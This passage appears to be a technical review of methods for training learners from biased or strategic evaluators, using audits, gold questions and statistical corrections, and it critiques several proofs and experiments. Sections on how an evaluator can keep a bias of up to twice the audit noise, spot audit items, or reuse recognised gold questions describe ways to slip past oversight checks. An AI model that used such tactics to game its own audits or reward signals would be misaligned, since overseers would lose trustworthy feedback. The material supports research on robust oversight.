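
(lowest l of any biased evaluator) − (highest l of any truthful evaluator) ≥ γ

Suppose first that this gap holds in every single audit. The proof then takes three lines:

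1. All evaluators start with equal weights. After n audits, the ratio of a biased evaluator's weight to a truthful one's is e^(−η × difference in total loss), which is at most e^(−ηγn).
2. Rescaling divides all weights by the same number, so it doesn't affect this ratio.
3. With B biased and H truthful evaluators, the ratio of the two groups' combined weights is therefore at most (B/H) × e^(−ηγn).

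Proposition 2, the published version of this bound, has the number of time steps t in the exponent, but it should have the number of audits n, because the weights change only in an audit. Since n is about pt, the decline with p = 0.1 takes ten times as many steps as the published formula gives. If ηγ = 0.5 and biased evaluators outnumber truthful ones four to one, the ratio falls below 1% after 12 audits, or about 120 steps.

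In practice, losses vary from audit to audit, so a biased evaluator can do well by luck for a while. If two evaluators' losses never differ by more than D, then with 95% probability luck adds at most ηD√(6n) to the exponent. This grows more slowly than the steady decline of ηγn, which outweighs it after about 6D²/γ² audits.

The size of the biased majority has little effect on the number of audits needed, because it enters the bound only through the factor B/H. With 999 biased evaluators and one truthful one, the ratio falls below 1% after 24 audits instead of 12.

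Errors in the known values slow the process. Suppose one evaluator always reports the truth, another always adds 1, and the known value z has noise with a standard deviation of 2. The evaluators' average losses are then 1.60 and 1.79, so the gap γ between them drops from 1 to about 0.2, and the learner needs at least five times as many audits. When Ghasemi and Crowley added noise of this size in simulations, true regret rose but still grew more slowly than time. They also argue that an evaluator who adapts to audits can keep a bias of at most twice the audit noise without losing influence.

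### Lava and candy

The grid world described earlier, in which 80% of evaluators overrate a worthless candy square, also has four lava squares, each with a true value of −50. The same evaluators report only −1 for lava, while the safety rule gives the true value.

When the learner audits a step into lava, the biased evaluators have a loss of 49 and the truthful ones a loss of 0. At η = 0.5, this audit multiplies the biased evaluators' relative weight by e^(−24.5), or about 1 in 44 billion. From then on, the learner relies almost entirely on the truthful evaluators, who give candy its true value of −0.1.

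However, ESA audits only actions that the learner takes, so the learner has to enter the lava to discover the lie. If ESA audits one step in ten, the learner enters lava ten times on average before the first useful audit, losing 500 in true reward. This doesn't matter in a simulation, but elsewhere the learner needs a way to check the rule and collect scores without taking the action. For a chatbot, developers can write a dangerous answer and ask the evaluators to score it without showing it to a user.

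The result also depends on how the test was designed. The learner checks what evaluators say about lava, but the lie that could mislead it is about candy. It can correct for the candy lie only because the same evaluators also lie about lava. If they had been honest about lava, they would have kept 80% of the weight and the learner would have gone for the candy.

The scale of the known value matters too. A rule usually shows only that an action is bad, but ESA needs a number to compare with the scores. Suppose developers set z at −50 for an action whose true reward is −10. An evaluator who accurately reports −10 has a loss of 40, while one who exaggerates to −50 has a loss of 0.

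### One good evaluator is enough

ESA's weight update comes from a much older problem, *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, N experts predict an outcome, the learner uses their predictions to make its own, and then it sees the outcome. Any number of experts can be bad, and their mistakes can follow any pattern.

If one expert is perfect, the learner can follow the majority of those who haven't yet made a mistake. Whenever this majority is wrong, the learner drops at least half of the remaining experts. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) explains that the learner therefore makes at most log₂N mistakes, where N is the number of experts. With ten experts, nine of them unreliable, that is at most three mistakes.

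When no expert is perfect, dropping people after one mistake would soon remove the good ones. The learner instead multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), with losses between 0 and 1, and follows each expert with a probability proportional to the expert's weight. The analysis tracks the total weight W, which starts at N:

1. The best expert ends with a weight of e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. W can't be smaller than this.
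2. In a round where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, a standard inequality shows that W shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value.
3. After n rounds with a total expected loss of L, this gives e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + nη²/8).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/8.

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is √(n ln N / 2). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most 107 more than the best expert, or 0.011 per round. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises to 0.019 per round.

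This argument gives ESA a guarantee that doesn't require informational dominance. If the learner scales losses to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses η well, the weighted score's average error over 500 audits of ten evaluators is at most 0.05 larger than the best evaluator's. But this guarantee covers only the audited cases. In the expert problem, the learner checks the same outcomes it wants to predict, whereas ESA checks evaluators on lava to learn whom to trust about candy.

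### How many outcomes does the learner need to see?

Checking every outcome may be expensive. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, analyses a *label-efficient* learner that sees only about m of n outcomes. In each round, it flips a biased coin and looks at the outcome with probability m/n. If it looks, it divides each expert's loss by m/n before updating the weights. With a probability of 0.1, for example, each observed loss counts ten times, which makes up on average for the nine losses it didn't see. The expected regret compared with the best expert is at most

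n × √(2 ln N / m)

Per round, this is √(2 ln N / m), which doesn't depend on the number of rounds, n. With ten experts, the bound is 0.21 per round for 100 checked outcomes, 0.07 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. The textbook also proves that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) shows that the number of checks only has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds for the regret per round to shrink to zero.

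The learner can make fewer checks by checking the outcome mainly when the experts disagree. If all of them make the same prediction, the learner does exactly as well as the best expert, so the outcome can't help it choose between them. Castro and colleagues calculate the lowest probability of checking that preserves the original guarantee. For small η it is close to 4x(1 − x), where x is the weighted share of experts who predict one of two outcomes. The learner checks every time when the experts are evenly split, 64% of the time when the split is 80 to 20, and 4% of the time when it is 99 to 1.

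If one expert's expected loss is lower than everyone else's by at least Δ in every round, this takes roughly √n/Δ² checks over n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.5, that is about 4,000 checks. ESA audits at a fixed rate, so it would use 100,000. Saving checks this way has a drawback for developers who want the truth itself, because a panel that agrees on a wrong answer triggers few checks.

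### Results with 80% biased evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulated environments, each with a biased majority of 80%.

| Environment | What biased evaluators reward | Learners without audits | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (10 runs) | Candy | Mean and median both led to candy | Avoided lava and candy |
| One-legged robot (5 runs) | Standing still | Mean led to standing still | Hopped forward, about as well as with the true reward |
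| One-step choice among ten actions (20 runs) | A wrong action | Mean and Dawid–Skene had regret proportional to time | Regret grew more slowly than time |

In another comparison, a learner that imitated the evaluators' majority earned a reward of about 0.94, while ESA earned 2.13.

In the one-step environment, they also varied the share of biased evaluators:

| Biased evaluators | Result |
|---|---|
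| 0% | ESA had slightly more regret than the methods without audits |
| 20% | Dawid and Skene's method did best |
| 40% | Dawid and Skene's method began to make costly errors, and ESA stayed close to zero regret |
| 60% | Dawid and Skene's method failed, and ESA still worked |
| 80% | Dawid and Skene's method did no better than plain averaging, and ESA still worked |
| 100% | Every method failed |

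Theory predicts the failures that occur without audits when 60% or more of the evaluators are biased. Ghasemi and Crowley attribute the early errors at 40% to the size of the bias, which pulls the panel's centre away from the truth even though most evaluators are honest.

These tests confirm that outside information helps, but they don't show that ESA uses it well, because none of the rival methods had access to the audits. Dawid and Skene's method, for example, could use a few known answers to choose between its solution and the mirror image. When 80% of evaluators reverse the truth, this alone might be enough to correct its results.

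### How much do the audits give away?

The robot test has a more serious problem, because its list of settings gives the audit signal as "Latent Reward (Ground Truth)", the reward the learner is supposed to be unable to observe. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghasemi and Crowley describe a weaker check, the "Progress Axiom", which tests whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but even this comes close to specifying the task.

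If the audits did reveal the true reward, the learner received it in about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps and could have learned without the evaluators. It could have used ten times the audited value as the reward in audited steps and zero in all others. This reward is much noisier than the true reward at every step, but it is unbiased because it has the same average.

The biased evaluators would also have been easy to catch. The true reward is roughly the robot's speed plus 1, while they report minus the speed, so the two differ by about 1 when the robot stands still and by about 5 when it moves forward at a speed of 2. The robot's training method, PPO, collects 2,048 steps before it first changes the policy, which allows for about 205 audits. If truthful evaluators have no noise, a gap of 1 is enough, even at the robot test's lower learning rate of 0.05, to cut the biased evaluators' share of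 the weight to about 0.01% before the robot starts learning to hop.

Comparison with a learner trained on audits alone would show how much the evaluators' scores add. *Learning When to Trust*, Ghasemi and Crowley's follow-up paper, lists such a learner among its baselines, but the original experiments have none. In the one-step environment, this learner might do well. A run of 5,000 steps has about 500 audits, or 50 for each of the ten actions if the learner tries them equally often. If each audit gives the action's true reward with noise of standard deviation 1, the learner can estimate every action's reward with a standard error of about 0.14.

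Judging evaluators should help more in larger problems. With ten evaluators, the learner needs only ten weights, however many situations it faces, while learning the reward from audits alone takes more audits as the number of situations grows. The robot test is large enough to show this advantage, but only if the audit signal reveals less than the full reward.

### What if every evaluator is biased?

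Ghasemi and Crowley write that when all evaluators are biased, ESA reduces every weight to zero and chooses at random, which they call a fail-safe state. The published algorithm can't do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every audit. If ten evaluators give the same false feedback, they all have the same loss, each keeps a weight of 0.1, and the learner follows that feedback. If nine overrate an action by 3 and the tenth overrates it by 2, the tenth gets nearly all the weight.

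The learner could detect this situation by recording each evaluator's loss as well as its weight. For instance, if truthful evaluators normally have an average loss of about 0.8 and the best evaluator on the panel has an average loss of 2, the learner has good reason to reject the whole panel. Developers would have to know roughly how noisy a truthful evaluator is, and decide what the learner should do when it has no feedback.

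### When a steady bias beats honest noise

Informational dominance can fail even when some evaluators are honest, because the loss |y − z| includes noise as well as bias. An evaluator who always adds 1 has a loss of 1 in every audit. An honest, unbiased evaluator whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 has an average loss of 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6. At η = 0.5, each audit multiplies the biased evaluator's relative weight by 1.35 on average, so after 20 audits it has nearly 400 times the weight of the honest one. Squaring the errors makes the problem worse, since the average loss is then 1 for the biased evaluator and 4 for the honest one.

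It is better to average each evaluator's errors before taking the absolute value. After 100 audits, the honest evaluator's average error is typically within 0.2 of zero, while the biased evaluator's is still 1. But an evaluator who overrates flattery by 1 and underrates corrections by 1 could have an average error of zero, so the learner has to average the errors separately for each kind of response.

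ESA also penalizes harmless errors. An evaluator who adds 2 to every score has a loss of 2, even though the shift usually doesn't affect which response is best. Auditing comparisons instead of scores would avoid this, because the learner would check only whether an evaluator prefers the better of two responses with known values.

Noise can also lead the learner to favor one honest evaluator over another who is equally good. Suppose both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their total losses drift apart by chance, and after 500 audits at η = 0.5, one typically has thousands of times the weight of the other. This introduces no bias, but the learner relies almost entirely on one evaluator and loses the benefit of averaging. A smaller learning rate reduces this gap but takes longer to remove biased evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley found that a rate of 0.1 slowed learning, while 2.0 was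 hardly better than 0.5.

### Gold questions

Companies that pay people to label data have long used a simpler audit. They mix *gold questions*, whose answers they already know, into the ordinary work. This avoids the lava problem because the developer chooses the test cases, so the learner doesn't have to find them by chance.

A short test can separate good evaluators from mediocre ones. If passing requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while one who is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance.

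Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for gold questions, which have known answers and are used to check the annotators of preference data. The answers must be clear, since a wrong answer to a close call is weak evidence about the annotator, and the questions must look like all the others. The researchers tested the second requirement with 90 paid annotators. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who made a mistake, and this difference was larger for the ordinary-looking gold questions.

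To find clear cases, Liu and colleagues pick the comparisons where an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, the model's choices matched human annotators' in more than 90% of the top tenth of comparisons by confidence. They suggest that experts then check the selection. Without that check, the gold answers would come from another evaluator, and if the reward model had learned to favour flattery, annotators who also favour it would pass. Clear cases are also better at catching carelessness than bias. An annotator with a mild preference for agreement may get every obvious comparison right and still let that preference decide the close ones.

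Paying a bonus for passing creates another problem, because annotators may work only as hard as the test requires. When annotators' effort is fixed, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, n, but Liu and colleagues prove that it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when annotators adjust their effort. At that slower rate, going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 14. In practice, they recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

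Gold questions don't suit every task. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that a paragraph has many good translations, so there is no single answer to check against. In their method, the developer waits until all the evaluators have finished, then chooses a few items at random and rates them, so evaluators can't recognise the test items while they work.

### Correcting the scores instead of choosing the evaluators

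A small set of verified answers can also be used to measure a bias and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, which combines a few verified labels with many cheap predictions. For an AI judge, the corrected average is

(judge's average on all items) − (judge's average error on the verified items)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any number of items if the verified items are a random sample of the same kind of items. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's responses are good. A judge approves 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, so it approves 73% overall. The judge scores 10,000 responses, and experts verify another 200.

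| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 73% | 0.4 points |
| 200 verified responses alone | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Judge, corrected | 60% | 3.0 points |
| Judge, corrected and weighted | 60% | 2.8 points |

The correction removes the 13-point bias, but the corrected estimate is only slightly more precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. With a bad judge, it can be less precise. If the judge approved half of all responses at random, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be 5.0 points.

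*PPI++* (2023) deals with bad judges by adding a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(average of the verified labels) + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the verified items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The method estimates the best λ from the data, and this value is about 0.66 in the example and 0 for the random judge. With enough data, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the verified labels alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, so the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 verified items. The same paper reports that the correction still works when a judge has several biases at once.

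Unlike ESA, this approach can correct a panel on which every evaluator is biased. But it corrects averages, not individual scores. To use it for choosing between responses, the learner has to estimate the bias separately for each kind of response, since subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose that, on average, a judge overrates agreeing responses by 0.5 and scores corrections accurately, and that its errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 1. To establish that corrections are better by 0.3, with a standard error of 0.15, developers would have to verify about 90 responses of each kind.

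The verified items must also resemble the items whose ratings need correcting, and safety rules rarely provide such a sample. In the grid world, the biased evaluators overrate lava by 49, but we can't tell from this how much they overrate candy. ESA can still use the lava audit because it assumes that people who lie about lava will also lie about candy.

A representative sample is harder to maintain during training. As the learner's behaviour changes, it produces responses unlike those the experts verified, and the old correction may no longer fit. The learner's choices also determine which responses are available to check. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most research on evaluating AI systems this way assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label. Newer methods relax this assumption, including one the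 paper develops for ranking language models when earlier comparisons determine which models people compare next.

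## What if an evaluator is honest only on some questions, or adapts to being checked?

Suppose evaluator A scores answers about maths accurately but reverses the ranking of answers about politics, and evaluator B does the opposite. In each subject, one response is worth 0.7 and another 0.4. If the learner gives A and B the weights w₁ and w₂, the better response leads by 0.3 × (w₁ − w₂) in maths and by 0.3 × (w₂ − w₁) in politics. These leads can't both be positive, so no fixed pair of weights works, even if the weights can be negative. Auditing doesn't help a learner with one weight per evaluator, because A and B make equally large errors on average. A learner that uses A's scores for maths and B's for politics picks the better response in both subjects.

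Many methods still use one number per evaluator. *REALM* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on noisy labels, ranked annotators correctly in all fifteen of its tests, but in those tests each annotator's true expertise was also a single number. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) instead estimates the best opinion for each situation and compares each adviser's opinion with it.

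### Trust that depends on the situation

Ghasemi and Crowley designed CESA-LinUCB, the method in *Learning When to Trust*, for evaluators who are honest only in some situations. It describes each situation by a list x of d numbers and assumes that each action's true reward is a weighted sum of them. In every round, the learner takes four steps:

1. It predicts how far to trust each evaluator m, using wₘ = σ(θₘ · x). Here θₘ · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
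2. It estimates each action's reward, adds a bonus that is larger where it has little data, and picks the action with the highest total.
3. With probability p, it audits the action and learns whether it was good (z = 1) or bad (z = 0). Evaluators whose scores were close to z get the label "reliable", and the learner adjusts each θₘ to make these labels more probable.
4. It updates the chosen action's reward formula by weighted regression, which minimises the sum of wₘ × (score − predicted reward)² over past scores, plus a small penalty on large coefficients.

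For example, let x contain a constant 1 and a second number that is +1 for maths and −1 for politics. With θ = (0, 3), the learner trusts an evaluator 95% on maths and 5% on politics. With θ = (3, 0), it trusts the evaluator 95% on both. Without the constant, the two trust scores would always add up to 100%, so the learner could never highly trust an evaluator on both subjects.

The audit labels can make an evaluator who scores everything at 1 look honest. That evaluator matches the audit whenever the learner picks a good action, so it passes more audits as the learner improves. An honest evaluator who gives a good action 0.7 might fail, depending on how close a score has to be to pass, which the paper doesn't specify.

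### What the regret bound promises

Ghasemi and Crowley state that, with high probability, true regret over T rounds is at most

√(T × V / p) + d√T + εT

up to constants and logarithmic factors. V is the *VC dimension*, which measures how complicated a boundary the trust model can draw between situations where an evaluator is honest and those where the evaluator isn't. For straight boundaries, V is d + 1. The tolerance ε is the largest bias an evaluator can have and still count as honest. The table uses a million rounds, d = 20, p = 5% and ε = 0.05.

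| Term | Source of the loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| √(T × V / p) | Trusting evaluators where they are biased | 0.02 |
| d√T | Learning the reward formulas | 0.02 |
| εT | Small biases that count as honest | 0.05 |

Per round, the bound's first two terms shrink as T grows, but the third doesn't, so the bound guarantees recovery of the best policy only if ε is zero. It is also loose over short runs. For 5,000 rounds, the first two terms add up to about 2,900, while measured regret in the main experiment levelled off near 100.

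The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **The trust model can represent the truth.** A straight boundary can separate maths from politics, but it can't describe an evaluator who lies about both political extremes and is honest about the centre.
- **Audit labels are informative.** In every situation, a label must be right with probability at least ½ + γ for some γ > 0. The number of audits needed grows like 1/γ², so labels that are right 60% of the time require 25 times as many audits as perfect ones.
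- **Bias affects the reward estimates.** The biases of evaluators the learner wrongly trusts must not cancel out in the regression. Ghasemi and Crowley include this condition because trust wouldn't matter otherwise.

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that trusting a biased evaluator can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. Take two honest evaluators and a third who adds 1 to the score of any response that agrees with the user. If the learner trusts all three, the agreeing response from the earlier example averages 0.73 and beats the correction's 0.7. The learner then loses 0.3 in every round, however much data it collects. If it trusts only one of the honest evaluators, it needs twice as many rounds for the same precision but still reaches the right answer. More generally, keeping a share ρ of the honest data multiplies the regret bound by 1/√ρ, so keeping a quarter of the data doubles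 the bound. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious trust threshold, although their printed algorithm has no threshold.

The proof of the regret bound has a gap here. For each round of misplaced trust, it counts only the loss in that round, but the biased scores stay in the regression and can mislead later choices. The proof allows the number of such rounds to grow like √T. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, known algorithms of this type lose up to about C√T when the total corruption is C. With C = √T, that loss would be proportional to T, so the existing results don't close the gap.

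### Two honest evaluators out of ten

In the main experiment, 20 numbers describe each situation and there are five possible actions. The panel is the one described earlier, with two honest evaluators, three who lie in half of all situations and five who score everything at about 1.0. Ghasemi and Crowley call this panel 80% adversarial, although the five constant scorers don't change how the mean score ranks the actions.

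Suppose the part-time liars report 1 − R for an action with true reward R. Without noise, the mean report is 0.5 + 0.5R where they are honest and 0.8 − 0.1R where they lie. The table shows three actions.

| Situations | Combined score | R = 0.7 | R = 0.4 | R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars honest | Mean | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Liars honest | Median | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Liars lying | Mean | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
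| Liars lying | Median | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In situations where the liars lie, three reversed scores outweigh two honest ones, so the mean reverses the ranking. The median falls halfway between the constant scores and the highest of the other five. In these situations, it stays between 0.75 and 1 whatever the true reward, and it can't be used to tell a reward of 0.3 from one of 0.7. A sixth constant scorer would keep the median at about 1.0 for every action in every situation.

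These averages alone don't guarantee that a linear learner fails. Suppose the two halves are mirror images, rewards are linear apart from a constant shared by all actions, and the learner tries every action equally often everywhere. One linear formula per action can't fit the change from +0.5R to −0.1R, so it fits the average, +0.2R, which ranks the actions correctly in both halves. In the experiment, the learner that used the mean still failed, perhaps because it tried each action mainly where that action already looked good.

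CESA-LinUCB succeeded by giving most of the weight to the two honest evaluators and little to those that always gave the same score. It varied the weight of the evaluators that lied only some of the time according to the situation, which a method with a single weight per evaluator can't do.

### How many audits does this take?

When Ghasemi and Crowley varied the audit rate, the trust model failed to settle at rates below about 1%. Results improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off. Over 5,000 rounds, rates of 1% and 5% give about 50 and 250 audits. Each evaluator's trust formula has about 20 unknown numbers, so it is unsurprising that 50 yes-or-no labels are too few. They link the levelling-off to the factor 1/√p in the regret bound, where p is the audit rate, but that factor has no particular point at which it levels off. It falls by 55% as p rises from 1% to 5%, and by another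 55% as p rises from 5% to 25%.

Random audits also miss rare situations. If evaluators lie in only 1% of situations, auditing 5% of 5,000 rounds checks those situations two or three times.

Ghasemi and Crowley call the comparison with an audit-only learner "discriminating", but they don't report how that learner did in either the results text or the figure captions. There is some reason to expect CESA-LinUCB to beat it, because each audit supplies a label for all ten evaluators, so 250 audits give every trust formula 250 labels. An audit-only learner gets a label for only one action per audit, which leaves about 50 labels for each of its five reward formulas.

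Ghasemi and Crowley also write that the first term's dependence on the audit rate can't be improved in general, because it matches their impossibility theorem, but the printed theorem doesn't establish this. It concerns two worlds that a learner can tell apart only by auditing disputed situations, with a fixed gap Δ between the actions. If an action's chance of passing an audit differs by Δ between the worlds, the learner needs about 1/Δ² such audits. With Δ = 0.3 and p = 5%, that is 11 audits, or about 220 disputed rounds, over which the learner loses at most 67 in true reward. This loss doesn't grow with T, whereas the first term of the upper bound is about 20,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

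A matching lower bound would need a gap Δ that shrinks as T grows. If Δ is about 1/√(pμT), where μ is the share of disputed situations, the learner can barely tell the worlds apart within T rounds, and its regret is about √(μT/p). This argument works only if audits are noisy. The theorem's proof defines an audit as revealing for certain whether an action is best, in which case one audit of a disputed situation is enough to tell the worlds apart.

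The upper bound may also be too high. The second assumption requires labels to be right by a fixed margin in every situation, and standard learning theory suggests that errors of trust then need grow no faster than the logarithm of T.

### How much bias can survive an audit?

CESA-LinUCB assumes that each evaluator's pattern of lying stays the same. In *Objective Decoupling*, Ghasemi and Crowley consider evaluators who adjust their bias to keep their influence. Suppose the audited value z is the true reward plus noise whose average size is σ, and honest evaluators report the true reward exactly. The argument for their *2σ theorem* has three steps:

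1. An honest evaluator's average loss, |score − z|, is σ.
2. If an adversary's scores miss the true reward by δ on average, the adversary's loss is at least δ − σ, because the noise can hide an error of only σ on average.
3. The adversary keeps pace with honest evaluators only if δ − σ ≤ σ, so δ can be at most 2σ.

Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that adversaries must either lose their influence or stop being effectively adversarial, and call the result a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium". But a bias of 2σ can change decisions. Let σ be 0.1, and let eight of ten equally weighted evaluators underrate the correction by 0.2 and overrate the agreeing response by 0.2. The correction then averages 0.54 and the agreeing response 0.56, so the worse response wins. If adversaries hold nearly all the weight, biases of this size can reverse any choice with a true gap below 4σ, but not those with larger gaps,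 so the theorem does limit the damage per round.

For a steady bias, the limit is stricter than the one in the theorem. Audit noise averages to zero, so an evaluator who overrates an action by b on average has an average loss of at least b, and falls behind if b exceeds σ. Even with a bias of σ, the evaluator could keep up only by knowing the noise in each audit. Without that knowledge, any constant bias raises the expected loss when the noise is normally distributed, though a small bias raises it only slightly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias is 0.1, the extra loss is about 0.004 per audit. At a learning rate of 0.5, cutting the evaluator's relative weight to a twentieth would take around 1,500 audits.

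However, the theorem is too optimistic when honest evaluators are noisy, because a steady bias can then have a smaller average loss than honest noise, as in the earlier example. This can happen even when audits are perfect (σ = 0), where the theorem rules out any bias.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested adaptation with simulated adversaries who changed their bias to maximise their trust weight, and the bias fell to nearly zero. This is expected, because an evaluator who wants only weight has no reason to lie. But an evaluator who wants a particular response to win would accept some loss of weight to change the decision.

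Such an evaluator gains little by saving its lies for later. The basic audit algorithm bases weights on total past losses, so an evaluator that returns to honesty doesn't regain the weight it lost. In the earlier example of eight biased evaluators who add 0.5 to agreeing responses, the correction ranks first after four audited lies. At an audit rate of 10%, that takes about 40 rounds of lying, whether the rounds are consecutive or months apart.

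### Why evaluators must not know what will be audited

These limits apply only to answers that might be audited. Both of Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithms collect the scores before deciding at random whether to audit, so evaluators must answer without knowing whether they will be audited. But a safety rule may cover only cases that are easy to recognise, such as lava in the grid world, and evaluators could be honest only in those cases.

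Suppose an evaluator gains a benefit g from lying and faces a penalty L if caught. If answers are audited with probability p, the evaluator gains on average by lying whenever g > pL. At p = 5%, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the benefit to deter lying. If the evaluator can recognise nine out of ten audits and answers those honestly, the chance of catching a lie falls to about 0.5%, and the penalty has to be about 200 times the benefit.

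Gold questions have the same problem. Liu and colleagues warn that having too few of them can leave a system open to attack by annotators. Developers with a small set have to reuse the questions, and annotators who compare the questions they were given may spot the repeats.

### When honest feedback changes with the learner

An evaluator's scores can also shift for good reasons. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route.

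| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same first step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage*, the long-run value of an action minus the value of the learner's current behaviour. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of +1 for a learner that usually picks the worst and −1 for one that usually picks the best.

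Some trainers praise a good action less once the learner has adopted it. An audit that compares each score with a fixed value would mistake such a trainer for a biased one, and a learner that treats the feedback as a fixed reward can also go wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example in which a robot trained with an earlier method unlearned a behaviour for this reason. Their method, COACH, uses the feedback directly to raise or lower the probability of the action. They prove that it converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve, if the feedback equals the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the current policy's average. Trainers can't see the policy, so they have to judge it by watching the learner.

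Comparing two actions at the same point in training avoids the problem, because the value of the current behaviour cancels out.

Sycophantic feedback can also depend on the policy, but it works in the opposite direction. *Objective Decoupling* defines it as a bias that grows with an action's probability under the current policy. Suppose evaluators add 0.5 × q to the score of a response that the learner gives with probability q. In the running example, the agreeing response then scores higher than the correction only if the learner already gives it more than 80% of the time. With the same evaluators, a learner that starts above 80% moves further towards agreement, while one that starts below 80% moves towards the correction.

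### Annotators who want influence

Some annotators may misreport to gain more say in the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that collecting feedback then becomes a problem of *mechanism design*, the study of rules under which people do best by being truthful.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed such a rule for annotators who report the probability that one response is better than another. The system later learns which response really was better, and multiplies each annotator's weight by

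1 − α × (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small step size. An annotator who believes the first response is better with probability 70% minimises the expected squared error by reporting exactly 70%. Since the new weight falls in a straight line with this error, honesty also gives the highest expected weight. The table compares the report that maximises this annotator's expected next weight under four rules.

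| Factor that multiplies the weight | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 − α × squared error | 70% |
| e^(−0.5 × squared error) | 75% |
| e^(−2 × squared error) | 93% |
| e^(−0.5 × absolute error), as in the basic audit algorithm | 100% |

The second and third rules are versions of *Hedge*, the exponential method for combining experts. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that neither Hedge nor estimating reliability by expectation–maximisation is truthful. Under expectation–maximisation, annotators can look more reliable by siding with the majority. CESA-LinUCB gives annotators a similar reason to exaggerate, since it checks whether their scores are close to 0 or 1. The last row applies when audits give yes-or-no answers.

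With N annotators, the truthful rule's regret compared with the best single annotator is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For ten annotators and 10,000 rounds, that is about 320, three times the bound for Hedge with honest experts. The rule also tolerates some errors in the outcomes. If 10% of them are wrong, an annotator who thinks an outcome has a 90% chance does best to report 82%. Hao and Duan prove that an error rate of e changes the best report by at most e and adds at most 2e to the regret per round.

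The truthfulness proof assumes that annotators care about their own weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose the step size α is 0.5 and one other annotator with the same weight reports 90%. An annotator who believes the probability is 70% maximizes their expected share in the next round by reporting about 66%. The distortion is much smaller at the small step sizes the theorem uses, but it isn't zero.

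The method also needs the outcome of every comparison, though the outcome can arrive late. Hao and Duan are thinking of tasks such as traffic reports, which road sensors can check afterwards. Most judgements of chatbot responses can't be checked this way. Applying the update only in randomly chosen audits would keep the incentive to be honest, but learning would be slower. And because each annotator still has a single weight, the rule can't handle evaluators A and B, who are each honest in only one subject.

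Whether a median is safe also depends on what annotators want. In the 2024 paper, they want the system to select their own report, so they all move towards the same arbitrary number. If they instead want the result to be as close as possible to their own view, and each reports a single number, the median gives them no reason to lie. Suppose nine annotators think a feature of the responses should have a weight of +0.1 and a tenth thinks it should have −0.5. If all of them report honestly, the average is +0.04. The tenth annotator can make the average negative by reporting −1, but the median stays at +0.1.

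*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the final policy. It proves that a single strategic annotator can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. But any method that removes every incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k annotators, or 10% for ten annotators. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either obey one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

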